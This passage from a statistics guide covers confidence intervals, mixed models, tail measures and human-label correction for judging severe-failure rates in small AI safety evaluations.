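There is also a technical gap. The t interval depends on the ratio of the average's error to its standard error, and this ratio is more skewed than the average itself. To a first approximation, its skewness is twice as large and has the opposite sign. The analyst can examine it by calculating

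T* = (x̄* − x̄)/(s*/√n)

for each resample, where x̄* and s* are the resample's mean and standard deviation. Plotting the T* values against quantiles of Student's t distribution is a closer check on the interval.

A bootstrap plot cannot include failures that are missing from the sample. Every bootstrap average lies between the lowest and highest observed scores, so if every observed score is zero, every bootstrap average is zero too. When a sample of 30 from the hidden-failure population contains no severe failure, its bootstrap averages form a nearly straight line with a very small spread around 0.10.

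Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 prompts. His simulations compare the percentile bootstrap with the intervals he recommends for single averages:

| Type of score | Recommended interval | Coverage, n = 15 | Worst case | Bootstrap coverage, n = 15 | n = 100 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Wilson | 95.6% | 90.8% | 69.4% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
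| Continuous, 0 to 1 | Logit-t | 95.4% | 90.4% | 86.2% | 94.0% | 37.4% |
| Ratings, 1 to 5 | Logit-t | 96.1% | 93.8% | 92.1% | 94.6% | 83.4% |

More elaborate bootstraps don't solve the problem. The BCa bootstrap, which adjusts the percentiles for bias and skewness, had 87.4% coverage for continuous scores with 15 prompts. Arawjo makes a partial exception for the smoothed bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to each resampled score. It did well for ratings and for differences between two models on continuous scores or ratings. But with 15 prompts, its coverage was only 88.8% for a single average of continuous scores and 68.4% for differences between pass/fail scores.

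Comparisons on real data gave similar results. Arawjo used random sets of 20 messages from a pool of 120 to test eight instructions for a small model that sorts customer-support messages. Percentile bootstrap intervals for the difference between two instructions contained the true difference 88% of the time, and BCa intervals 82%.

### Modelling the difficulty of each prompt

Another approach is to model how the scores arise. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises a February 2026 report, NIST AI 800-3, that applies generalized linear mixed models to AI evaluations. For pass/fail scores, such a model typically has the form

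logit(pᵢⱼ) = aᵢ + bⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that language model i passes question j, aᵢ describes the ability of the language model and bⱼ the easiness of the question. The bⱼ usually come from a normal distribution whose spread the analyst estimates from the data. Averaging the fitted probabilities over that distribution gives an estimate for the wider population of questions.

NIST used data from 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. For performance on the wider population of questions, the mixed models gave average scores similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. Running each question several times also narrowed the intervals, without the extra assumptions of the mixed models.

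The extra precision depends on those assumptions. In the simple form above, they are that the logit describes how ability and easiness combine, that a question's easiness is the same for every language model, and that easiness is normally distributed across questions. NIST says that mixed models estimate uncertainty more efficiently when "well specified", and that they offer some ways to check the assumptions.

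A Q–Q plot of the estimated bⱼ is one such check, but it has the same weakness as a plot of the scores. If 2% of prompts trigger a severe failure, the true bⱼ form two groups, and a small test may contain only the larger one. A safety test also gives little information about the bⱼ when every language model refuses nearly every prompt.

Mixed models are more useful for separating variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to one question. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which the tested AI models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the results were fairly consistent for each question but varied a lot between questions, while on formal fallacies the pattern was reversed. In a safety evaluation, mixed models can help distinguish an AI model that always fails on a few prompts from one that occasionally fails on many. The developer of the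 first can look for what those prompts have in common.

### Reporting the worst scores

An average can hide severe failures, so it makes sense to report a measure of the worst (highest) scores too. But with 30 prompts, the worst 5% is only one or two prompts, so CVaR95, the average over that 5%, gives little information beyond the highest score.

In the hidden-failure example, the true CVaR95 is 0.48. A sample of 30 gives an estimate of about 0.16 if it contains no severe failure and about 0.69 if it contains one. No estimate from a typical sample is close to the true value, because the number of severe failures in a sample must be a whole number.

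More detailed descriptions of the tail need far larger samples. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) examined the tail index, which measures how slowly extreme scores become rarer. A small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, completed prompts with and without random noise in its internal representation of the text, and a classifier scored the toxicity of its output. With 2,000 prompts per condition, the noise appeared to raise the tail index from 0.69 to 0.97, but each estimate used only the top 100 scores. With 30,000 prompts per condition, the values were 0.907 and 0.916, a gap about 30 times smaller.

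The small samples passed a test of whether their tails fitted the assumed distribution, just as small samples often pass a normality test. Their wide, overlapping confidence intervals were a better warning. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in the tail index takes about 1,570 tail scores per condition, or more than 31,000 prompts if the tail is the top 5%.

In small evaluations, a simpler measure works better, namely the share of responses with severe scores. Before running the prompts, the analyst chooses a threshold, such as 0.75, and counts any score at or above it as a severe failure. Each response then either passes or fails, so the Clopper–Pearson interval applies. For 30 responses with no severe failure, the analyst would report the highest score and state that the severe failure rate could be as high as 11.6%. The same method works for scores without an upper limit,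 such as those in *SHARP*, which have no guaranteed interval around the average.

### What the plot is still good for

The Q–Q plot remains useful for choosing which responses to read. A person can read every response to 30 prompts, but with 400 prompts they can start with the responses behind isolated points at the top of the plot, the scores on either side of a gap, and any long run of identical scores.

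An isolated point may be a judge error, and a run of identical scores may mean that the judge gave a default score to responses it couldn't parse. A gap may separate two kinds of prompt, such as direct requests and requests disguised as fiction. If so, the analyst can report the two groups separately, but should test the split on new prompts, because a group chosen for its high scores will tend to look worse than it is.

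Mistakes found this way can't show how far off the average is, because the analyst chose those responses for their unusual scores. To estimate that error, a person should label a random sample of responses. Arawjo uses prediction-powered inference to combine the human and judge scores. In its simplest form, the corrected average is the judge's average on the unlabelled responses plus the average of the human score minus the judge score on the labelled ones. If the judge's average is 0.20 and people score the labelled responses 0.05 lower than the judge does, the corrected average is 0.15. The interval also includes the uncertainty in that correction.

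Arawjo advises labelling at least 30 responses. Each judge score adds less information than a human label. Suppose the judge scores 300 responses, people label 30 of them, and the squared correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.4. The combined estimate is then about as precise as one from 47 human labels. Treating the 300 judge scores as human labels would make the interval much too narrow.

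### A procedure that doesn't depend on the plot

An analyst can avoid the selection problems of preliminary tests by choosing the interval before seeing the plot. Zhou took this approach, fixing the sample size, thresholds and decision rules before the main run of 30,000 prompts.

1. **Define the average.** Decide which population of prompts it describes and which units are independent. If prompts come in families, the family is the unit and n is the number of families. Family averages need an interval for scores between 0 and 1, even if the individual scores are pass/fail.

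2. **Choose the interval by score type.** Use the second column to describe the general uncertainty and the third to support a claim that harm is below some limit.

| Scores | General uncertainty | Upper limit for a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
| Harm scores from 0 to 1 | Logit-t | Betting or Hoeffding |
| Ratings from 1 to 5, converted to 0 to 1 | Logit-t | Betting or Hoeffding |

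3. **Write down the other choices.** These include the number of prompts, the judge, the score that counts as severe and the version of the software. Defaults change: PyPI's *evalstats* page for version 0.2.0 of Arawjo's package gives the smoothed bootstrap as the default for comparisons of non-binary scores, whereas his later paper recommends other intervals for them. The version in the paper reports no statistics for fewer than 15 prompts. Below that number, it is better to print every score.

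4. **Run the evaluation, draw the plot and read the responses it points to.** Keep every severe failure that a person confirms. Report any judge errors, and estimate their effect on the average from a random sample of human labels. Don't switch to another interval because of the plot's shape.

5. **Add one severe failure and recalculate.** Put one extra score of 1 into the data and see how far the upper limit moves. For 0 failures in 30 prompts, the Clopper–Pearson limit rises from 11.6% to 16.7%. For the 30 mild harm scores, the logit-t limit rises from 0.112 to 0.202, but for 400 such scores it rises only from 0.103 to 0.108. If one more failure would overturn the safety claim, run more prompts before making it.
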